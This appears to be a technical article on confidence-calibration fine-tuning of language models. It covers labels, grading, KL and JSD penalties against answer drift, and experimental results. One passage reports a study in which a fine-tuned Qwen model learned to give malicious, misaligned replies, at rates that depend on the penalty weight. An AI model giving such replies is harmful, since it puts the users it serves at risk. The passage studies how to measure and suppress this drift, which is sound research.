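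Their proof also leaves out two features of the actual training. First, it assumes a loss that scores the number itself, but they train the model to write the number as text. Second, they keep an equal number of examples for each label value, because the model always or never solved many of the questions and 61% of the labels were therefore exactly 0 or 1. This stops the model from learning to write only extreme numbers, but it also changes how often answers of a given kind are right in the training data. So only experiments can show whether the result is calibrated.

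There is also a way to make labels without an answer key. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) takes the model's own reply to a True/False question as the target for its written confidence. Models tend to say "True" to whatever answer the prompt contains, so the method compares the answer a with K alternative answers d₁, …, d_K:

label = exp(P_True(a)/τ) / ( exp(P_True(a)/τ) + Σ_k exp(P_True(d_k)/τ) )

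Here P_True is the probability of "True", and τ sets how sharply the label responds to differences in P_True. With τ = 0.1, an answer with a P_True of 0.9 gets a label of 0.87 if three alternatives each have a P_True of 0.6. If the alternatives each have 0.85, the label drops to 0.35, because the model would accept almost any answer. This method needs no grading, but the labels contain no information beyond the model's own True/False judgments. If a model gives a misconception a much higher P_True than the alternatives, it will learn to state the misconception with high confidence. Grades from an answer key can correct that.

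### Grading the answers

Software can easily grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the model's letter with the key. Answers in the model's own words are harder to grade. The simplest rule, substring match, counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. It rejects "NYC" when the reference answer is "New York City", and it accepts a reply that lists several wrong answers along with the right one.

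Kapoor and colleagues instead give GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent. They instruct it to overlook small differences in formatting but to fail a reply that offers two different answers. A language model can also consider context. If the question is about moving quickly on foot and the reply is "a bank run", the grader should fail the reply even though it contains the word "run".

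To check the graders, some of the researchers graded answers from Llama 2 13B Chat by hand in five MMLU subjects. They then compared the accuracy that each method gave the model with the accuracy from the human grades. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
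| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 was closest on average, but Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was faster and cheaper. It did slightly worse than substring match in anatomy and mathematics.

The table probably understates the number of wrong grades, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if a model is right a third of the time, a grader that fails 20% of the right answers and passes 10% of the wrong ones would produce exactly the right accuracy, although 13% of the grades would be wrong. An average gap of 8.7 points means that at least 8.7% of the grades differed from the human ones, and the share could be much higher.

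Wrong grades carry over into the learned confidence, because the model learns the probability that the grader will accept an answer. If the grader fails a share a of right answers and passes a share b of wrong ones, then for answers that are right with probability q the model learns to report

q · (1 − a) + (1 − q) · b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.7q. Answers that are always right get a confidence of 0.8, answers that are always wrong get 0.1, and answers that are right 70% of the time get 0.59. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC against the true grades worsens less than calibration does.

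This holds only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. If it marks right answers wrong more often in anatomy than in philosophy, or more often when the answers are long, the model learns to be less confident about anatomy or long answers. An evaluation that uses the same grader will count this as good calibration, because the confidence matches the grades. A separate check, such as a sample of human grades, is needed to reveal the error.

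Jang and colleagues tested the extreme case by replacing the labels with random ones. Llama 3.2 3B's ECE on school mathematics was then about 0.11, which is 0.05 higher than after training on correct labels but still only about half of the 0.21 it had before training. Its accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower than with correct labels. A model can lower its ECE just by no longer reporting very high confidence on everything, without learning which answers are wrong. Jang and colleagues don't report AUROC for this test, though random labels should harm it most.

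### What the 2024 experiments found

In *Calibration-Tuning*, Kapoor and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice MMLU questions that they had not used for confidence training. The original instruction-tuned model answered 49.3% of them correctly. It continued to write the answers, while the confidence-tuned model responded to the uncertainty query.

| Model replying to the query | ECE | Accuracy on the query |
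|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.3% | 53.0% |
| Tuned model | 12.1% | 64.0% |

Accuracy on the query is the share of answers for which the more probable reply, "yes" or "no", matches the grade. Because 49.3% of the answers were right, a model that always said "no" would score 50.7%. The original model scored barely higher than that, so the rise to 64.0% is more impressive than the fall in ECE, which was modest and occurred in only 39 of the 57 subjects.

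Temperature scaling on the probabilities of the answer letters gave an ECE of 12.5%, close to the tuned model's, when Kapoor and colleagues chose the temperature on MMLU's own training questions. When they chose it on other datasets, as they had to for confidence training, ECE was 31.0%. On this evidence, confidence training takes more compute than temperature scaling, and its main advantage is that it doesn't need graded examples from the test's subject matter.

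The later paper covers the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 training questions from 16 public datasets on subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension. With the penalty term, the tuned models had an average ECE of 10.8% and an average AUROC of 0.716. Confidence scores that rank answers this well can help a user decide which ones to check, but many wrong answers still get high confidence.

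They also varied the amount of training data, down to 200 graded answers. About 1,000 were enough to beat the untrained methods on open-ended questions, and worked almost as well as 20,000. More data kept helping, but only slightly after about 5,000. This makes the method practical in fields where only an expert can grade the answers, since a small team could grade 1,000 by hand. Each training run took only about one to three GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics card working for a day.

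An outside comparison suggests that calibration tuning improves only the model's reply to the uncertainty query. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) used calibration tuning on Llama 2 7B and 13B as a baseline for its own method. On two sets of questions, semantic entropy, which is how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, predicted mistakes slightly less well after calibration tuning than before. In one case, AUROC fell from 0.747 to 0.729. All the measures in this comparison, including semantic entropy, come from the probabilities of the answers, and none from the reply to the uncertainty query. Calibration tuning trains only that reply and tries to leave the answers alone, so there was little reason to expect these measures to improve.

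### Results on newer models

Newer models still need this kind of training. Wang and colleagues asked three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, to solve mathematics problems and state their confidence. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was also high when their answers were wrong.

The two studies that trained newer models on success rates or mixed labels both had the model write its confidence as a number. These are their results on mathematics, the subject they trained on:

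| Model | Study | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Jang and colleagues | 0.207 | 0.057 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Jang and colleagues | 0.193 | 0.055 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | Wang and colleagues | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Jang and colleagues trained on about 750 problems from GSM8K, with ten sampled answers to each, which fits the finding that the method needs little data. Before training, their two models' written confidence was no better than chance at picking out mistakes. Afterwards, Llama's confidence ranked answers better than Kapoor and colleagues' tuned models did on average. The comparison favors Llama, because Jang and colleagues tested on problems from the same collection they had trained on.

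The results for Qwen3 8B are averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. Wang and colleagues generated more than 1.8 million responses and kept 34,900 for training. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues' loss, theirs covers the reasoning and answer on correct responses as well as the confidence on every response. The model therefore gets some training in solving problems, but its accuracy changed little, from 59.3% to 58.5%. In Jang and colleagues' study, the loss covered only the confidence, yet accuracy on GSM8K rose by two to three percentage points and the tuned models wrote longer solutions.

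An ECE of 0.142 is a large improvement on 0.344 but is still high. On questions outside mathematics, Qwen3's ECE also fell, but its AUROC dropped from 0.66 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues present this supervised stage as preparation for reinforcement learning, and they got their best results by combining the two.

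## How does a KL penalty hold the answers still while confidence changes?

Confidence training can change a model's answers as a side effect, because a LoRA adapter's correction applies at every token. A training step that makes "yes" less likely after "Jupiter" also slightly shifts the probabilities of the answer tokens. Kapoor and colleagues use a KL penalty to stop these shifts from building up over thousands of steps.

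### Why drift spoils the labels

If the model's answers drift during fine-tuning, a developer who has already tested them has to test them again. The correctness labels also become out of date, because they grade the original model's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the same problem in a related task, where a model learns to predict how its own answers would change if the prompt were different.

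Drift makes some labels more stale than others. A grade for a particular answer stays true, because "Jupiter" is wrong whichever model gives it, but the mix of answers changes. Suppose the original model is right on 70% of questions of some kind, and training teaches it to report 0.7 for them. If drift lowers its accuracy on them to 60%, it will be overconfident by ten percentage points, even though it learned its labels perfectly. Success rates have this problem too, and drift also makes the rates themselves out of date, because each one measures the original model.

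Researchers could generate and grade new answers throughout training, but holding the answers still takes less work.

### The full loss

In *Calibration-Tuning*, the loss for one graded answer has two parts:

loss = −log p_θ(correctness label | question, answer, query) + κ · D(p₀, p_θ)

Here p₀ stands for the original model's probabilities and p_θ for the tuned model's. D is a divergence between them, and κ sets how much it counts. Kapoor and colleagues use κ = 1. The two parts act on different tokens:

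| Part of the loss | Tokens it covers | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | The reply to the uncertainty query | More probability on the reply that matches the label |
| Penalty | The answer to the question | Next-token probabilities closer to the original model's |

Computing the penalty requires the next-token distributions of both the fine-tuned model and the original at each answer token. With a LoRA adapter, this doesn't take a second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off gives the original probabilities.

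Training a model to stay close to its earlier outputs is an older idea than confidence training. In 2016, Li and Hoiem proposed "learning without forgetting" for image classifiers. They recorded a network's outputs on the images for a new task, then trained it on that task with an extra loss for departing from the recorded outputs. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty, which they called KL control, to keep a melody-writing model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues did the same in 2019 for language models trained on human preferences. In these reinforcement learning methods, the reward and the penalty apply to the same text, so they conflict directly. Confidence training has the advantage that it aims to change one piece of text, the stated confidence, and preserve another, the answer.

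### Splitting the divergence

KL divergence separates neatly into a part for the answer and a part for the confidence. The probability of an answer y followed by a confidence reply c is p(y) · p(c | y), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log [ p₀(y, c) / p_θ(y, c) ] = log [ p₀(y) / p_θ(y) ] + log [ p₀(c | y) / p_θ(c | y) ]

Averaging both sides over answers and replies from the original model gives

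KL(answer and confidence) = KL(answer) + average over answers of KL(confidence given the answer)

Suppose the original model answers "Jupiter" with probability 0.7 and "Saturn" with probability 0.3, and its confidence is 0.8 either way. After training, it gives the same answers with the same probabilities, but its confidence is 0.4 in "Jupiter" and 0.9 in "Saturn". The answer term is zero. The confidence term is 0.7 × 0.335 + 0.3 × 0.044, or about 0.248 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A penalty on the answer term alone is therefore zero, although the model's confidence has changed a great deal.

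A penalty on both terms would oppose the purpose of the training. If a share q of similar answers is right and the original confidence in them is c₀, the confidence that minimizes the log loss plus κ times the KL divergence from the original reply is

(q + κ · c₀) / (1 + κ)

This is a weighted average of the true accuracy and the original model's confidence. If 40% of the answers are right and the original model reports 0.8, then κ = 1 gives a confidence of 0.6, and κ = 9 gives 0.76. More training data wouldn't remove this error, because the penalty moves the minimum of the loss.

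The split also helps interpret measurements of drift. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) measures how much KL divergence confidence training produced in each type of token. The digits that state the confidence changed far more per token than the reasoning did, but most of the total divergence came from the reasoning because it has so many more tokens.

### How one set of weights can do both

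Fine-tuning can change the model's confidence without changing its answers, even though both depend on the same weights, because the activations are different when the model writes an answer and when it replies to the confidence query.

The simplest adapter adds a correction b · (a · v) to a layer's output, where v is the incoming activation, a is a row of trainable numbers and b is a column of them. Suppose v is (1, 0) while the model is answering and (1, 1) while it is replying to the query. If a = (0, 1), the correction is zero during the answer and b during the reply, so the adapter changes only the confidence even though the same weights are in use both times.

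Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for such corrections. It also helps that the query comes after the answer. A language model reads from left to right, so the query can't influence the answer directly, and the weights are the only link between the two. When the model states its confidence before answering, this protection disappears, and Jang and colleagues found that the penalty then matters much more.

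The penalty itself leads training toward corrections that leave the answers alone. Let δ be the change in all the trainable weights. At δ = 0 the two models are identical and the KL divergence is zero. It can't be negative, so δ = 0 is the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero in every direction. For small changes, what remains is the curvature:

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) ≈ ½ · δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the answers' log-probabilities respond to each combination of weight changes. If a weight change δ doesn't affect the answers, Fδ is zero and the penalty is close to zero. Halving a change that does affect them cuts the penalty to a quarter.

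The formula is easy to check when there are only two possible answers. If one has probability p and training shifts the gap between their logits by s, the penalty is approximately ½ · p(1 − p) · s². Moving a probability from 0.7 to 0.6 takes a shift of 0.442, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.0205, compared with the exact value of 0.0216.

Fisher information can also guide the choice of training data. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects fine-tuning examples partly by how much drift they are expected to cause in a model's other behavior. In one test, the model's KL divergence on held-out text was 4.00, compared with 4.21 for DSIR, another selection method. A third method, Prismatic, did better than both when its training loss included a KL penalty, so predicting drift did not make the penalty unnecessary.

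### Why some drift remains

A penalty with a finite weight makes drift expensive without forbidding it. Suppose that shifting the logit gap between two answers would also improve the confidence, lowering the confidence loss by g for each unit of shift. The slope of KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) along the same direction equals the change in the answer's probability so far. Training settles where the two balance:

change in the answer's probability = g / κ

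With g = 0.05 and κ = 1, an answer that began at 0.70 ends at 0.65. With κ = 10, it ends at 0.695. The drift is zero only if κ is infinite or g is zero. g is zero when the model can get all the available improvement in confidence from directions that don't change the answers.

At the first training step, the gradient of the KL penalty is zero because the tuned model still matches the original model. That step therefore follows only the confidence loss, including any part of it that changes the answers. The penalty starts to correct those changes only in later steps, so a run that stops early may end before the answers have recovered.

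How much a stronger penalty costs can be seen in a different setting. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examines unwanted behavior that a model picks up while it learns a task from training data. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the unwanted behavior was malicious replies, and the researchers varied the weight of a KL penalty:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned replies | Accuracy on the trained task |
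|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

Neither column has a point where the penalty removes the side effect without also weakening the intended effect of training. In confidence training, the corresponding drawback of a high κ would be worse calibration. This drawback should be smaller, since the penalty doesn't cover the tokens that training aims to change, but it isn't guaranteed to be zero.

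Kapoor and colleagues found drift at κ = 1. When their tuned Llama 2 7B wrote the answers as well as judging them, accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and ECE rose from 12.1% to 13.6%. At least 2.3% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong, and the share could be higher, because answers that went from wrong to right would offset some of the losses. The tuned model's accuracy on the uncertainty query barely changed. The rise in ECE fits the stale-label account, though one comparison on one model can't establish it. An adapter for the larger Llama 2 13B, calibration-tuning's *Llama 2 13b hf ct choice*, comes with a warning that using it to write answers may hurt both accuracy and the confidence estimates.

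The penalty also opposes improvements. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) points out that it pulls a model back toward its starting point whether a change was harmful or beneficial. In the paper's tests of a range of KL weights in two model families, larger weights generally reduced the unintended changes from fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues used no penalty by default, and their models became more accurate at school mathematics after confidence training. A strong penalty would probably have removed some of that gain.

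### KL in either direction, or Jensen-Shannon

D can be any measure that is zero when the two distributions match. The direction KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ), which averages over the original model's probabilities, is called forward KL. Reverse KL is KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), which averages over the tuned model's. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, m = ½(p₀ + p_θ):

JSD(p₀, p_θ) = ½ · KL(p₀ ‖ m) + ½ · KL(p_θ ‖ m)

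It is the same in both directions and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693 nats. KL has no upper limit. For a question with two possible answers, the three measures compare as follows, in nats:

| Original probabilities | Tuned probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.0216 | 0.0226 | 0.0055 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
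| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 |

Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when tuning changes the model's answer probabilities only slightly. But forward KL gives a large penalty when the tuned model drops an answer the original often gave, while reverse KL does so when the tuned model starts giving an answer the original almost never gave.

Kapoor and colleagues label the rows of their results table "w/o KL" and "w/ KL", but the penalty they describe is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). They chose JSD because it worked best in practice, and they write that either direction of KL was "insufficient for optimal performance". They don't report results for the two KL directions, so it's hard to know how large the difference was.

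The direction of the KL penalty might matter because minimizing forward KL encourages a model to spread its probability over everything the original might output, while minimizing reverse KL lets it concentrate on one of the original's likely answers. This difference matters most when a model is too simple to match its target. Here the tuned model starts as an exact copy of the target, so the direction should make little difference when drift is small.

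The strength of the penalty may be a better explanation. For small changes, JSD is about a quarter of KL, because each distribution is half as far from the average as from the other distribution, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Replacing KL with JSD at the same κ therefore makes the penalty about four times weaker. A fair comparison would test each measure at several values of κ.

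JSD also resists large changes less. In the second row of the table, where an answer's probability has gone from 0.5 to 0.001, forward KL pulls the logits back about 170 times as hard as JSD does. With JSD, a few answers can therefore change completely and then be pulled back only weakly. That could help confidence training if those answers would otherwise dominate the loss, but it makes JSD the wrong choice if the goal is to keep every answer the same.

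### Which tokens the penalty covers

An answer usually has more than one token, and the answer term splits again, into one KL divergence per token:

KL(answer) = Σ_t average over earlier tokens of KL( p₀(next token) ‖ p_θ(next token) )

For forward KL, the earlier tokens in this average have to come from the original model's answers. Reverse KL needs answers from the tuned model instead, which means generating new text during training. To save work, researchers often approximate the penalty by computing it on text they already have.

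Kapoor and colleagues apply their KL penalty to the reference answer. For the question about moons, the penalty covers the tokens of "Saturn", even though the model said "Jupiter". This makes no difference at the first token, because the model has read only the prompt by then and the comparison covers every possible first token, including the start of "Jupiter". The penalty protects later tokens less well. If the model's usual answer is "Jupiter, which has 95 known moons", the penalty never compares the two models on what follows "Jupiter". This gap doesn't exist for single-letter multiple-choice answers, and it should be small for short answers.

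This gap would be serious for a long solution, where most of the text depends on what the model has already written. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) train two models to state their confidence when answering medical questions about images. They apply forward KL to the reasoning and answers that the model generated before training. Because this text is fixed, they compute the original model's probabilities once and store only those of the k most probable tokens at each position.

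When the sum covers only the top k tokens, the penalty is no longer a true KL divergence and can fall below zero. As written, it is lowest when the tuned model gives all the probability to those tokens, in their original proportions. So it mildly rewards the model for dropping rare tokens, which wouldn't change a greedy answer but would make sampled answers less varied.

Fine-tuning for other purposes uses similar shortcuts. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 744-billion-weight model on example conversations with a penalty of weight 0.1. Instead of comparing whole distributions, it uses only the token that comes next in the example:

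r − 1 − log r, where r = p₀(token) / p_θ(token)

The per-token penalty is zero when the tuned and original models give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Its average over tokens sampled from the tuned model equals the reverse KL. Its average over tokens from someone else's examples equals neither direction of KL, but the penalty still keeps the tuned model close to the original on those tokens.

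| Source | Divergence | Text it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | JSD | The reference answer |
| Jang and colleagues (optional) | Reverse KL | Reasoning and answers from the model |
| Senoglu and colleagues | Forward KL on the top k tokens | Reasoning and answers from the original model |
| *Would this change your answer?* | KL on the full vocabulary | General chat conversations |
| *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* | One-token estimate | Example replies |

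The KL weights in these studies are not comparable, because Jang and colleagues sum the divergence over all the tokens, while Senoglu and colleagues average it. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B's solutions to school mathematics problems were about 227 tokens long, so on a typical solution the same weight would be about 227 times as strong with a sum as with an average.

### What counts as unchanged

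When a paper reports that the answers stayed the same, it may mean that the probabilities hardly moved, that greedy decoding still picks the same answers, or only that accuracy is the same. The KL penalty directly limits only how far the probabilities move.

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on how far they can have moved. For any set S of possible answers,

| p₀(S) − p_θ(S) | ≤ √(KL / 2)

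For JSD the corresponding limit is √(2 · JSD). If KL(answer) is 0.0216, the probability of any answer or group of answers can have changed by at most 0.104. In the example where 0.7 became 0.6, the change was 0.1, so the limit can be close to the actual change. The limit also applies to long answers if the divergence covers the whole text. A 200-token solution with an average divergence of 0.0001 per token has a total divergence of 0.02, so the probability of reaching a correct final answer can't have changed by more than 0.1.

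When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability can still lead greedy decoding to a different answer. The top token is guaranteed to stay on top only if its lead is more than twice the Pinsker limit, because it can lose that much probability while the runner-up gains the same amount. With a divergence of 0.0216, the lead must be at least 0.21. A long solution has many tokens where the top choice could change, and one different word early on can alter everything after it.

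Unchanged accuracy is the weakest of the three. If five answers go from right to wrong and five go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers have changed. Senoglu and colleagues report that accuracy moved by no more than 0.8 percentage points on the two sets of medical questions they hadn't trained on. On the set they had trained on, it rose by 10.0 points for one model and 7.3 for the other, which means that many answers changed despite the penalty. They picked their training settings from among those with the highest validation accuracy, which may explain part of the rise.

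All these limits apply to one prompt at a time, but training minimizes an average over many. An average divergence of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts could come from a divergence of 0.001 on each prompt, or from 1 on a single prompt and 0 on the rest. With that average, at most a tenth of the prompts can have a divergence above 0.01, but we can't tell which ones from the average.

A penalty computed only on the training prompts doesn't limit how the model changes on other prompts. If it covers only trivia questions, the model could start writing worse code without increasing the loss. *Would this change your answer?* instead computes the penalty on ordinary chat conversations, which it adds to only 1% of the training samples of a Qwen3 8B model. The paper concludes that the penalty holds the model's behavior fixed everywhere except on the questions it was training for, so a developer could apply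 such training to a finished model. Chat conversations are a sensible choice because they resemble what the model will see in use, but an average over a sample of them can't guarantee that behavior stays fixed everywhere.

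## What happens in experiments when the penalty is removed?

Few published experiments train the same model with and without the penalty, and their results differ. Kapoor and colleagues found much worse calibration without it, and Senoglu and colleagues found many more wrong answers. Jang and colleagues found no harm from removing it, provided the model stated its confidence after answering.

### Worse calibration on the same answers

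In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues trained their six Llama 2 and Mistral models with and without the penalty. These are the averages:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

Removing the penalty nearly tripled the calibration error but hardly changed how well the confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The penalty therefore matters a lot to someone who needs answers given 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time, but little to someone who only wants to know which answers to check first. The table doesn't show how much the results varied across the six models, so the 1.4-point difference in AUROC could be chance.

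The original model wrote the answers in both cases, so the answers and their grades were the same, and answer drift can't explain this result. The penalty must have improved the confidence itself, even though it doesn't cover the reply to the uncertainty query.

The penalty may work as general regularization, meaning that it keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Memorizing thousands of grades makes a model overconfident about new answers, and probably requires large weight changes. Those changes would also tend to disturb the answer tokens, so a penalty on those tokens would discourage memorizing. Kapoor and colleagues don't test this explanation.

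Overconfidence alone could produce numbers like theirs. Suppose a model sorts 100 answers into two groups of 50, with 35 right answers in one and 15 in the other. If it reports 0.70 for the better group and 0.30 for the other, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.70. If it reports 0.99 and 0.01, its AUROC is still 0.70 but its ECE is 0.29.

Confidence that is consistently too high could produce the same figures in the table. If the model reported 0.99 and 0.59, its ECE would also be 0.29 and its AUROC 0.70. Temperature scaling could distinguish the two cases. A temperature of about 5.4 turns 0.99 and 0.01 back into 0.70 and 0.30, but no temperature can bring 0.59 down to 0.30. Kapoor and colleagues give ECE after temperature scaling in their main results, but it is unclear whether they also rescaled the figures in this table. If they did, reports that are too extreme, such as 0.99 and 0.01, are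 a less convincing explanation, because rescaling should have corrected much of the error.

A more direct test would replace the penalty with another form of regularization, such as shorter training or a smaller adapter. If ECE fell just as far, the improvement would not depend on holding the answer probabilities in place. AUROC barely changed, which makes it less likely that the penalty works by preserving knowledge the model needs to judge answers. A model that had lost such knowledge should also be worse at ranking answers.

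### Accuracy lost despite the penalty

The effect on answers shows up only when the tuned model writes them. When Kapoor and colleagues had the tuned model do so in *Calibration-Tuning*, accuracy fell by 2.3 points despite the penalty. The abstract's claim that calibration tuning works "without affecting accuracy" is true only when the original model keeps writing the answers. The comparison shows that some drift remained, but without a run at κ = 0, it doesn't show how much the penalty prevented.

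### Stating confidence before or after the reasoning

Jang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K with different penalty weights, including zero. In one format, the model solved the problem and then answered a question about its confidence. In the other, it stated its confidence before it began to reason.

When the tuned model stated its confidence before its answer, it was less accurate than the original model at the KL penalty weights tested, and its accuracy dropped sharply as the weight approached zero. When it stated its confidence after its answer, it was more accurate and better calibrated than the original, even without the penalty.

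Jang and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, a model that states its confidence first can improve its calibration in ways that make its reasoning worse. This is possible in principle, since a model that gets every answer wrong and always reports 0% confidence has an ECE of zero. But their training loss doesn't reward worse answers. They computed the labels from answers sampled before training, so giving worse answers wouldn't bring the stated confidence any closer to its label.

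The damage is more likely a side effect. Training changes the confidence statement that the model writes before it reasons, and the model then solves the problem with that statement in its context. If the statement is "10", the model may go on to write a poor solution, because poor solutions tend to follow such statements. Stating confidence first also had no clear benefit for calibration. Jang and colleagues asked a tuned model for its confidence before and after it reasoned, and the two sets of confidences were about equally well calibrated.

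Training without the penalty can change the answers without making them worse. The results below are for training with no penalty and with confidence stated after the answer. They cover GSM8K and two test sets that weren't part of the training, MATH-500 (500 high-school math problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Lengths are in tokens.

| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
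|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B | 68.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 289 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 250 | 292 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 56.6% | 417 | 559 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.0% | 56.4% | 445 | 478 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4% | 69.5% | 211 | 293 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.1% | 56.8% | 106 | 115 |

Llama's gain on MATH-500 means that at least 77 of the 500 answers went from wrong to right. Qwen's gain there was seven problems, which could easily be chance. Jang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for self-checking, such as recalculating, and found it in 20% of the tuned Llama's GSM8K solutions, compared with under 1.5% before training. The solutions were longest when the model's confidence was low.

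The labels seem to matter for this improvement. After training on random labels, Llama got 69.2% of the GSM8K problems right, close to where it had started, and its solutions averaged 239 tokens instead of 289. The accuracy difference is weak evidence, at only about two points on some 1,300 problems, but the difference in length also suggests that the labels matter.

A developer who wants a better mathematics model would welcome these changes, but they are answer drift if the goal is only to add a confidence estimate.

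### Medical questions about images

Senoglu and colleagues found much more damage without the penalty. They trained MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B on 4,000 questions from a collection called OmniMedVQA, then tested them on new questions from it and on two other collections, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA. The models gave a short rationale, an answer and then a confidence score. The table shows accuracy with a penalty weight of 1 and with no penalty:

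| Test | Model | Original model | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | MedGemma | 70.5% | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| OmniMedVQA | Qwen2-VL | 58.7% | 66.0% | 54.8% |
| PMC-VQA | MedGemma | 45.5% | 46.3% | 31.3% |
| PMC-VQA | Qwen2-VL | 48.8% | 49.0% | 32.8% |
| MedXpertQA | MedGemma | 23.8% | 23.4% | 12.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Qwen2-VL | 19.8% | 19.4% | 18.2% |

Senoglu and colleagues computed the penalty only on OmniMedVQA questions, but it kept accuracy nearly steady on the other two collections. Without the penalty, both models' accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 14 to 16 points.

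On OmniMedVQA, accuracy rose for both models even with the penalty. MedGemma's accuracy also rose by 8 points without the penalty, so the penalty can't be the main cause of its gain. The grades may be part of the cause, because they indicate which answers are right on questions of this kind, and a model could use some of that information when it answers.

MedGemma's 12.1% on MedXpertQA is far below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among the prompt's four options. This suggests that many replies contained no usable answer, rather than a wrong one. Senoglu and colleagues report a similar problem with Qwen2-VL's confidence scores on OmniMedVQA. Without the penalty, 22% of the scores were not in the required format, and many of these were written as fractions. With the penalty, all 3,000 were in the right format. The penalty therefore protected the ability to follow formatting instructions,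 among other things.

The effect on confidence was mixed:

| Test | Model | ECE with | ECE without | AUROC with | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | MedGemma | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0.926 | 0.877 |
| OmniMedVQA | Qwen2-VL | 0.136 | 0.066 | 0.884 | 0.656 |
| PMC-VQA | MedGemma | 0.097 | 0.153 | 0.640 | 0.704 |
| PMC-VQA | Qwen2-VL | 0.058 | 0.193 | 0.703 | 0.628 |
| MedXpertQA | MedGemma | 0.184 | 0.390 | 0.514 | 0.613 |
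| MedXpertQA | Qwen2-VL | 0.314 | 0.349 | 0.487 | 0.517 |

Removing the penalty lowered ECE on the collection the models had trained on and raised it on the other two. This fits with the penalty acting as regularization, because an overfitted model does well on questions similar to its training data and badly on different ones. The AUROC figures are harder to interpret because the two versions of each model gave different answers. A garbled reply may be easy to recognize as wrong, so AUROC can rise without the model getting better at judging sensible answers. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the answers were identical.

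The experiment probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses when trained without the penalty. When Senoglu and colleagues searched for good training settings, they tried penalty weights from 1 to 5 but not 0. A developer who planned to train without a penalty might choose a lower learning rate or stop earlier, and lose less accuracy.

A KL penalty isn't the only way to get this protection. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also train models to write a confidence score. According to Senoglu and colleagues, *ConfTuner* protects the answers by adding an ordinary log loss on the model's own outputs. If the original model's answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, the average of this loss is

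average of −log p_θ(y) = KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) + entropy of p₀

The entropy measures how varied the original model's answers are, and training can't change it. Minimizing this log loss is therefore the same as minimizing forward KL, but noisier because it relies on samples. When Senoglu and colleagues retrained both models with *ConfTuner* on the same 4,000 questions, accuracy on the two unseen collections changed by 1.1 to 2.0 points, somewhat more than with their own penalty but far less than with no penalty.

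### Why the two studies disagree

Senoglu and colleagues' models stated their confidence after answering, an order that Jang and colleagues had found safe without a penalty. This order is therefore not enough to protect the answers.

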